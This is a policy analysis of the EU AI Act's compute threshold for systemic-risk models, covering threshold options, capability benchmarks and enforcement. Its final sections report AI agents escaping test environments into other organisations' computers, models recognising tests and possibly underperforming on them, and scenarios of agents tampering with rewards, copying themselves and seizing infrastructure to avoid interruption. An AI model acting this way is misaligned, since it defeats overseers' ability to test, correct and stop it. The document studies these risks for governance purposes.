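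More recent figures are mixed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Each dollar also buys more computation than it did a year before. These figures include the compute that serves customers, so they don't measure training runs. But if the world's supply grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run can grow fivefold a year only by doubling its share of that supply each year, which cannot go on for long.

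Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary even more. Epoch AI's report on model counts gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, and the highest published estimates of catch-up are far above that.

| Aim | Assumed yearly rate | Threshold in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the frontier | Compute grows 2.5× | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Follow the frontier | Compute grows 5× | 1.25 × 10^27 |
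| Hold a level of capability | Efficiency improves 1.8× | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Hold a level of capability | Efficiency improves 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Hold a level of capability | Efficiency improves 5.3× | 6.7 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest rates in the table, the two thresholds are about 90 times apart, one above 10^25 and one below it. The Commission could use better data to decide how far to move the number, but whether to raise or lower it depends on what the presumption is for.

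### How many models each threshold covers

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it thinks used less but cannot rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Google's video generator Veo 3, so the total is higher now. Epoch counts each base model once, regardless of how many fine-tuned versions followed.

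Many of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer published too little, the researchers often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus is listed at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is too high by the same factor, the true figure is about 7 × 10^24, below the threshold.

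The 33 models came from only twelve developers, including one in Europe, France's Mistral. This matters because people in the debate switch between counting models and counting providers. A company that releases ten models above the threshold has more work than a company with one, but it can reuse most of its procedures, and the AI Office deals with the same staff for all ten.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Epoch AI's projections focus on higher thresholds. They cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attracted many citations, so they may miss many models well below the frontier.

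| Threshold | Count or forecast |
|---|---|
| 10^25, fixed | 33 known by mid-2025; 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26, fixed | About 30 by the start of 2027 (10–80 across scenarios); 235 by 2030 (61–528) |
| 10^27, fixed | More than 100 by 2030 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 11 models a year in 2030 (3–56) |

The ranges in Epoch AI's rows come from two scenarios, one in which investment stalls and one in which it booms. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database, so they would share any errors in it. But the pattern is probably robust, since it depends only on continued growth in compute. Any fixed threshold eventually covers many models, and raising it tenfold delays that by a year or two. The number of covered models stays low only if the threshold rises with the compute used in the largest training run.

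### Keep it, raise it, lower it or tie it to the largest run

Descriptions of a compute threshold as high or low go out of date quickly. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* followed Heim and Koessler in describing the trade-off. A threshold above the frontier would cover new capabilities that are hard to predict, while one at the frontier might include models that are already dangerous. The paper placed the frontier at 10^25 FLOP and described 10^26 as above it, although Grok-3, released the month before, had been trained with more than four times 10^26.

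**Keeping 10^25** has advantages despite the figure's age. It lies between the two thresholds calculated above, 27 times higher than the one that holds capability fixed and 125 times lower than the one that follows the frontier. Companies have planned around it, and those that plan training runs a year ahead value a stable threshold. The code of practice also reduces the burden for smaller models trained alongside a large one. In a talk on the code, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the French organisation SaferAI gave the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and protects the smaller two in a similar way, it has little left to do for them. This doesn't help a newcomer whose only model is just over the threshold.

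The most common proposal is to raise the threshold to 10^26. The industry submission in the German lobby register proposed doing this before the rules began to apply in August 2025. Its reason was that 10^25 would bring in less capable models than the law was meant to cover. The change would have shortened the list drastically at that time. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a number, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. GPT-4.5 and Mistral's two large models, at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, would have dropped out.

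A threshold of 10^26 in mid-2025 might also have excluded o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. The definition is supposed to capture the most advanced models in the world, and o3 was one of them. Epoch AI gives no figure for o3 but thinks it was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, for which it estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the base was that size, OpenAI would have had to use another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP on later training to reach 10^26. The risk of missing such a model is smaller now that companies train with more compute, but so is the benefit of a higher threshold, because many more models have passed 10^26.

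If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could still end up in the stricter tier, but the burden of proof would shift from the provider to the Commission.

**Lowering the threshold** has had few advocates lately. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, called 10^25 too high in December 2023. Efficiency gains since then have strengthened the case for a lower threshold for anyone concerned with a model's absolute capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats the falling compute requirement as a key challenge for any threshold, and notes that the EU's power to update the number leaves open how experts would choose a new one. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the models that did most to discredit the current figure.

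Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would make the list of covered models far longer. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Fewer would exceed 10^24, but the number grows every year. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about 700,000 dollars, which a start-up or a group of universities can afford. If every developer above the lower threshold owed the full set of duties, the law would burden many whose models are years behind the frontier. A lighter tier that required only a notification would suit a lower threshold better, but creating that tier would take a new law because a delegated act cannot do it.

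**Tying the threshold to the largest run** fits the Act's definition best and keeps the list short, but Grok-3 shows that such a rule could be erratic. Until February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in a day. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month, would have fallen below the new threshold, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an older and weaker model, would have stayed above it. Under this rule, a company could release its competitors from the presumption by training its own model wastefully.

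An average over the five or ten largest training runs, updated once a year, would be steadier. The Commission would still need reliable figures for those runs, including runs by companies that don't sell in Europe, and providers would be subject to a threshold calculated from their rivals' trade secrets. A yearly delegated act that published the number and the reason for it would avoid most of these problems. The Commission would decide whether the threshold should follow the frontier or track a fixed level of capability, but it would have to defend that choice in public each year.

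### The push for a revision

The Commission published the final code of practice on 10 July 2025. The same day, the independent experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, issued a statement on what else the Commission should do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reproduces the statement in full on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

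The chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to it, and that they had told the AI Office so repeatedly. Their reason was that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They thought 10^25 might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They named four tools:

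- updating the threshold;
- a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption, which the Act already allows in exceptional cases;
- thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities;
- enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

The statement contains no new number and doesn't use the word "raise". MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised it as a call to increase the threshold, which is a fair inference, since every argument in the passage is that the presumption covers too many models. Campos went further in his talk and said the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26. They may have done so elsewhere, but Bengio didn't endorse that figure in the joint statement.

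The chairs' remarks about staff help explain why a scientist who fears a catastrophe might want fewer models under scrutiny. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. That would provide 7 to 20 people per provider if there were 5 to 15 providers, but less than one person per model if there were 165 models. They also complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and asked for a foresight unit. Without one, the Commission would struggle to choose a new threshold, let alone revise it regularly.

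The proposal for enforcement priorities has some legal support. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the stricter tier, and that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. On that reading, a model above 10^25 FLOP that presents no systemic risk doesn't belong in the tier. But under Article 51(1), a model "shall be classified" in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and the text lists no further condition. A provider that relied on the paper's reading would be taking a risk until a court endorsed it.

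Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In 2023, they and a third government had tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct. A threshold of 10^26 would have freed the models Mistral had in July 2025 from the presumption. Bengio and the French government could therefore support the same amendment, though the government wanted fewer obligations for French companies and he wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the most capable models. They would disagree once a European company built one of those models.

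Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission would present its plan on 18 September 2025 to the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, since it could change the number by itself through a delegated act. No delegated act followed that autumn or winter.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of secondary legislation for the year, which MLex saw and LexisNexis summarised. The list included a review of the compute threshold among its priorities, below the procedural rules for enforcement and fines, and "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission was thus prepared to review the threshold before settling how else to identify a dangerous model. That order is easier, but it leaves the presumption as dependent on compute as before.

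Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update by 9 April. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

The European Union's simplification law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It appears to have left the 10^25 FLOP threshold unchanged. Its opening recitals cover matters such as small companies, staff training and a ban on sexual deepfakes, and the Commission had wanted to handle the threshold separately. The Commission's guidance still describes the threshold as under review.

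The 2023 threshold was therefore still in force when the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August. A few days earlier, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission in an open letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers developing the most capable models. The chairs had the same group in mind in 2025, and officials can concentrate on it without waiting for a new threshold.

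The Commission seems to be focusing its enforcement on a small group of companies. Its safety requests of autumn 2026 went to about ten firms, which is within the range of 5 to 15 that the chairs had assumed, but fewer than the twelve developers that had models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. A company outside that group may not hear from the Commission for years, but it must still meet every obligation in Article 55. The Commission can also change its enforcement priorities far more easily than it can change the threshold.

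## Classifying models by what they can do

The Act already lets the Commission move a small but capable model into the stricter tier, or take a large but weak one out, without changing the compute threshold. Researchers have proposed capability tests to make these decisions more systematic, and some researchers would give the tests more weight than compute. Such tests are closer to the law's purpose than a count of operations, but they are much easier to get wrong.

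### The routes in the Act that don't depend on compute

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model can qualify as having systemic risk on benchmark results alone, whatever its training compute. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that condition. Read literally, this obliges even the developer of a small model to notify if the model matches the best in the world. But the Commission appears to have named no benchmark or score that would establish whether a model qualifies. Developers therefore have to judge their own models, and a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties can plausibly claim to be unsure.

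Under Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, any benchmarks the Commission chose should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A good test of general ability could predict the first two without predicting systemic risk.

The Commission can designate a model after an overall assessment against a list of criteria, without needing a compute total or a set score. The first criteria in *Annex XIII* (Prighter's copy of the official text) concern the scale of training: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute, which the Commission may infer from estimated cost, time or energy use. The others are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach in the internal market, and its number of registered end-users. The annex doesn't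 rank these criteria or require a model to meet all of them. The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act, so it could add a particular test without a new law.

### A strong model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-R1 took, and the model scores as well as the best on the market. The presumption doesn't apply, and the company doesn't notify. The AI Office could still act on the published scores, or the scientific panel could send it a "qualified alert".

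The scientific panel can issue an alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. If the panel lacks facts, a third of its members can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain documents from the provider. The AI Office may refuse the request (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

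After an alert, the Commission informs the board of member states and may demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the provider to take measures. It may also designate the model. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, and the panel in this example has seen only high scores. This probably matters little, because the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative using the same evidence.

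The company would point out that its compute is well below the threshold. It might add that the model's reach is modest because only 3,000 businesses have access to it. The main argument for designation would be the benchmark results. Since the annex doesn't weight its criteria, the Commission could designate the model largely on those results, provided it explained why they indicate capabilities equivalent to those the presumption is meant to cover.

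The provider would then have to meet the obligations in Article 55, and the Commission would add the model to a public list. After six months the provider could request a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The easiest reason to find would be that other models have improved, because a model that matched the most capable ones in January may trail them by July. The Commission has to consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

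The main weakness of this route is that it can be slow. Article 52 sets no deadline for designating a model, and if designation took a year, the model might no longer be among the most advanced. If the company has released the weights, people can keep using their copies whatever the Commission decides.

### A weak model above the threshold

A second company plans to spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that works in all the EU's official languages, and the model turns out to be well behind the leading ones in capability. The company must notify the Commission, but it may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

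A provider will probably have to notify the Commission before it can argue well against the presumption of systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the two-week notification period can start before training does, when the provider has only an estimate of its compute. The provider could test smaller versions of the model and extrapolate, but scaling laws predict individual abilities poorly, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. The provider's case would be far stronger once it could show the finished model's scores.

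The Act also leaves unclear what the company has to prove. The presumption concerns capabilities, while Article 52(2) refers to systemic risks. Low scores in science, mathematics and programming would show that the model isn't among the most advanced, which ought to be enough because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission might still ask about particular dangers, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that it should rarely accept such arguments.

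If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the stricter tier. Article 52(5) lets providers request reassessment only if the Commission designated their models. The first company, whose model was once at the frontier, can therefore ask to leave the tier after six months. The second company has no such right, even though its model was never at the frontier. The Commission could presumably agree to reassess that model, but Article 52 doesn't require it to consider the request.

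### Tests for named dangers

Some critics of compute thresholds haven't offered a replacement. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a think tank project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, among others, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) urge the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds as distillation and small specialised models advance. Much of what they propose is for companies to share information about incidents after release. That would help officials respond to harm, but not decide in advance which models to put in the stricter tier.

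Scientists who propose another basis for classification differ on what officials should measure, and the choice of measure largely determines who has the data and when it becomes available.

| Basis | Measure | Who has the data | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Ability to help with, say, a biological attack | Developer and outside experts | During and after training | Expensive; misses dangers nobody thought to test |
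| General score | Combined benchmark results | Developer, with checks by officials | After training | Tests saturate; bad test runs mislead |
| Ability profile | Difficulty level reached in each domain | Developer or independent testers | After training | Shows breadth better than danger |
| Combined tests | General ability, then harmful behaviour | Developer, officials and outside experts | After training | Safety tests are immature |
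| Impact or reach | Users and dependent products | Companies that host the model | After release | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Developer | Spending or revenue | The company's accounts | Before training | Misses a small, efficient developer |

Capability thresholds for specific dangers, which Koessler and colleagues prefer for most safety decisions, are the closest to existing practice at the large developers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, with the option of basing those thresholds on capabilities. The companies' frameworks still lack common standards. That is tolerable for voluntary policies but awkward for a legal trigger, because two similar models could end up in different tiers if each developer wrote its own definition of a dangerous capability.

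Researchers can test for a dangerous capability with an uplift study, which compares how well people complete a task with and without the model's help. If novices with the model get much further through a laboratory procedure than novices with only a search engine, the model has passed a meaningful threshold. Such a study takes far more time and money than testing the model with exam questions. It may also find no uplift only because the participants used the model badly.

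The advantage of classifying models by dangerous capabilities is that the threshold stays tied to the danger, however far the leading models advance. But someone has to think of a danger before anyone can test for it, while a broad measure such as compute brings new kinds of models to officials' attention. Tests for specific dangers therefore work better as one reason to designate a model as posing systemic risk than as the only criterion.

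### One score for general ability

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. In one, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) try to express the Act's comparison with the most advanced models as a number. They do not speak for the Commission, and they leave open whether it could use their method for the legal classification.

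They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam; GPQA Diamond, the set of doctoral-level science questions; the hardest level of the MATH competition problems; and HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of columns in a table that accounts for as much of the variation between rows as possible. Here each row is a model and each column a benchmark. The first combination explained 69% of the variation, and they treat it as a measure of general capability. With benchmark results written as fractions, the formula is:

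Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The four benchmarks have almost equal weight when their scores are put on a common scale, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same order. The constant shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking.

An official sets a threshold by picking a reference model that is just capable enough to belong in the tier. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. The table compares some of their results with the estimates of training compute given earlier.

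| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Over 10^25 FLOP? | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 | about 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | −2.66 | No | No |

The score puts DeepSeek-V3 above its threshold and Llama 3.1 405B below it, the reverse of how compute classifies them, and DeepSeek-V3 is very probably the more capable model. The score could also classify the two hypothetical models. The strong one would score 3.07, well over the threshold, if it got 80%, 70%, 90% and 95% on the four benchmarks, and the weak one would score 0.20 if it got 68%, 36%, 40% and 80%.

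The result for DeepSeek-R1 is badly wrong. It ranked third from bottom, behind much smaller and older models, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. It scored 7% on the science questions, where DeepSeek had reported 71.5% and random guessing would get about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues flag the problem and call the exercise a proof of concept. But a developer that wanted to keep a reasoning model out of the tier could get the same result by setting the token limit too low, and an official who looked only at the total might not notice.

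Their robustness checks don't address that kind of error. They added random noise to the results and measured how much the ranking changed. Based on the statistic they report, noise of about five percentage points would have made about 23 of the 528 pairs of models swap places. The overall ranking is stable, but a small error can still decide the legal status of a model near the cutoff. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, four more correct answers would have taken Mistral's model past GPT-4o.

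The choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of compute threshold. Nine of the 33 models qualify if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do if it is OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues regarded GPT-4o as out of date by July 2025 and suggested o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as a more realistic reference. Anyone who wants more or fewer models in the tier would argue about the reference model instead of the compute threshold.

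They propose several ways to keep the burden on providers small. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or did poorly on the science and mathematics questions, would need no further tests. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, in which they use tools to work through programming and machine-learning tasks. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark should cost at most $1,000 to run and take one skilled person at most three days to set up and run. This is very little compared with the duties in Article 55, so cost is a poor argument for relying on compute alone.

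### Profiles of ability, and tests of behaviour

José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who study AI evaluation, have worked on a measure that gives more detail than a single score. Another Joint Research Centre study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), examines which models count as general-purpose. The Commission currently decides this with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A conference paper on the framework, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, divides ability into four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

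The framework uses a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels, which Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi helped develop. An annotator, often a language model with written instructions, rates how much of each ability a test question requires, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Testers then find the level at which a model succeeds about half the time. For example, a model might reach level 4 in reasoning and level 3 in comprehension. The framework combines the domain scores into one measure of generality.

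This approach handles outdated tests better, since new and harder questions can go on the same scale as the old ones. An official could also see why a model qualified, which isn't possible with a single total. To use the approach for systemic risk, the Commission would have to decide in how many domains a model must match the leading models. The Act gives no guidance on a model that leads in reasoning but trails in every other domain. Such a profile is also of little use for identifying a narrow dangerous skill, because its domains are too broad to separate knowledge of viruses from knowledge of plants.

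In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes combining capability tests with tests of harmful behaviour. Every general-purpose model would go through an inexpensive first screen for general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a minimum, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then be tested for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. He reasons that models below the frontier can still be dangerous and that very capable ones may not be.

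He concedes that the second half of this scheme isn't ready. Many safety tests are narrow, and some use questions that language models wrote, which can be unreliable. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a weak model that behaves badly may not qualify however many safety tests it fails. A very capable model shouldn't escape the tier by passing them either, because its good behaviour may depend on safeguards that a user can remove from a downloaded copy. The safety tests would be more useful for deciding which precautions a provider must take once its model is in the tier.

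### Why test results can mislead

Except for some early tests of partly trained models, all these results arrive after training, too late for precautions needed during it. Some capabilities are discovered even later. According to the Act's own Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

Benchmarks also become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum score, and reviewing the whole set every six months. Scores can rise sharply in that time, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5%. On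 3 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. A committee that met every six months could have found the test too hard to separate the leading models at one meeting, and a model scoring above 60% by the next.

Saturation can be hard to recognise when a test has errors. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is one of the benchmarks Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested using in part. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them, or about 82 tasks, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 tasks might therefore score only about 84%. Under the one-point rule, the benchmark might never count as saturated unless the regulator lowered the maximum to allow for the errors, which the proposal permits. OpenAI also found that leading models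 had seen some of the tasks in training, which can raise scores.

Scores also depend on the tools and effort that go into a test. On the same day in September, ARC Prize reported a second result for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, from a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. If the law had drawn a line at 80%, the model would have been above the line in one test and below it in the other. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose a fixed, modest set-up because it is fair for ranking models against each other. But such a set-up is wrong for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, because an attacker will use the best tools available.

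A company with a reason to score low can exploit all this. The proposal relies partly on customers avoiding models with poor results, and on a ban on training with the test questions. If officials got substantially better results using the methods a company claimed to have used, the officials' results would prevail. That last safeguard is the strongest, but it requires officials who can run the tests themselves. The AI Office has begun to address part of the problem by developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed the plan with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Those evaluators would examine models already in the stricter tier, but they could also help decide which models belong there.

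The safeguards deal with dishonest developers, but a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In 2025 Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues asked language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for chance. Recognising a test doesn't help a model answer a hard science question, so this matters less for general ability scores, unless the model has learned to underperform on tests. It matters a great deal for tests of behaviour, where a model might act safely only because the situation looks artificial. Vanschoren's second stage is therefore more vulnerable to this problem than his first.

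Despite these problems, capability tests run by competent testers are no worse than compute at identifying the most advanced models, and the comparison between DeepSeek and Llama is strong evidence that they can be better. But the tests make a poor automatic trigger because each result depends on choices that a provider can dispute. It would be more sensible to use compute to decide which companies must submit test results, and then use the results to decide which of those companies must meet the full set of duties. The present Act only approximates this. It would come closer if the Commission accepted rebuttals after training and stopped treating them as rare exceptions. The Commission would still need to designate strong models that fall below the compute threshold.

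### Lines drawn by reach or by developer

In November 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University suggested basing tiers on a model's demonstrated impact, such as the number of products and people that depended on it, rather than inferring its impact from compute. Annex XIII includes a version of this idea, presuming that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union can access it. This satisfies one criterion for designation but doesn't by itself put the model in the tier. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose instead counting the people who actually use a model each month. Companies that host the model would report the figures, and reach would matter only when it ran into the millions. They are concerned mainly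 with political or cultural bias and misinformation, which can come from ordinary use of a mediocre model. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already but are unlikely to be catastrophic. A count of users would miss a dangerous model that only a few people had, and it can't include everyone who runs a downloaded copy at home.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that American law should regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than regulate each model or use. The trigger could be a company's annual spending on AI research and development. This would cover models the company uses only internally, and it wouldn't depend on how the company divides its compute between pre-training and later stages. California's law of September 2025 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those that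 also have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act also takes revenue into account. A revenue test spares start-ups, but also any well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A spending test would catch that laboratory, but might miss a developer that matched the leaders while spending much less, as DeepSeek seems to have done. The EU could not adopt either test through a delegated act, because Article 51 classifies models, not companies.

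### The scientific panel

Any serious use of capability tests in the EU will depend partly on the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk and helps develop benchmarks. Its members may also carry out evaluations for the Commission. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Members serve renewable two-year terms and must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers. At least 80% must come from the EU and its close partner countries, such as Norway, with no more than three from any one country. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

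Several panel members have taken positions on how to classify models. Yoshua Bengio joined the call in July 2025 to update the compute threshold and develop others based on capabilities. Markus Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, accepts compute as a first filter. Hobbhahn, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi bring experience from the Joint Research Centre's work on measuring capability. None of the five treats 10^25 FLOP as a measure of danger, and most have worked on finding something better to use alongside it. Their positions don't show how the other 55 members would vote. The panel can only advise the Commission, which decides whether to designate a model and can ignore an alert.

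The panel appears to have published no advice on the threshold. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none, though it records a special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents and related technical developments. The panel normally has to publish its opinions and recommendations, except for confidential business information, so any formal advice on the threshold should eventually become public. Members may have discussed the threshold in private.

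## Does compute track loss of control?

The incidents that the panel met to discuss in October 2026 involved AI agents that got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. Bengio, Russell and other scientists had warned for years that people could lose control of such systems. Training compute is mainly a guide to an agent's capability, but in their papers they argue that the danger also depends on how developers train the agent and what it can reach.

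### What the scientists feared

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe how people could lose control of a system built in good faith. Developers train agents by rewarding certain behaviour, but the reward usually captures only part of what they want, and no set of training examples covers every situation. An agent may therefore pursue something its developers never intended. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, people may be unable to stop it. It could copy itself onto servers around the world, as computer worms do, or acquire money and human allies.

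The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, also describes a slower route to loss of control that doesn't require AI systems to plot against people. In this scenario, AI systems become faster and cheaper than employees, and competition pushes companies, governments and armed forces to rely on them and to stop paying people to check the systems' decisions.

Bengio and colleagues want the most urgent scrutiny for "the few most powerful systems", and would spare small, predictable models. They ask governments to monitor how companies use supercomputers, but they would tie strict requirements to capability, with policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. They give no figure in FLOP. Only a few models were above 10^25 FLOP when they first circulated the paper in October 2023, but more than a few are now.

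In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Bengio and Russell, propose forbidding developers to build "long-term planning agents" above a certain level of capability and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. These agents are algorithms designed to compare plans and prefer the one that better serves a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward far into the future. If such an agent is capable enough, it has a reason to remove people from the process, because people can withhold the reward.

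Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in September 2024 in a podcast interview with Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. In earlier work, Cohen had assumed an agent that:

- forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do;
- gathers information whenever it is worth the cost;
- can't rule out in advance that tampering with its own reward signal would bring it a high reward;
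- can experiment with that signal cheaply.

Cohen concludes that if this agent could also take over the infrastructure it depends on, it probably would, and would then keep using resources to make interruption less likely. He doesn't predict that companies will build such an agent. He thought the language models of 2024 resembled it only slightly, because their strength came from imitating human text and the reinforcement learning added on top was weak. Companies have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so this point is much less reassuring now.

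The proposal uses compute to help decide which agents are too capable. Cohen would list the abilities an agent needs to escape control, then estimate the resources and type of training it takes to produce them. When Kraus asked whether that meant counting operations, Cohen said that was one possible way to do it, though a crude one. Regulators would look for a number of operations below which they were confident that no agent could escape. Cohen didn't commit to a figure but thought the exponent might be in the twenties or thirties, a range that includes the EU's threshold and totals far beyond any training run so far.

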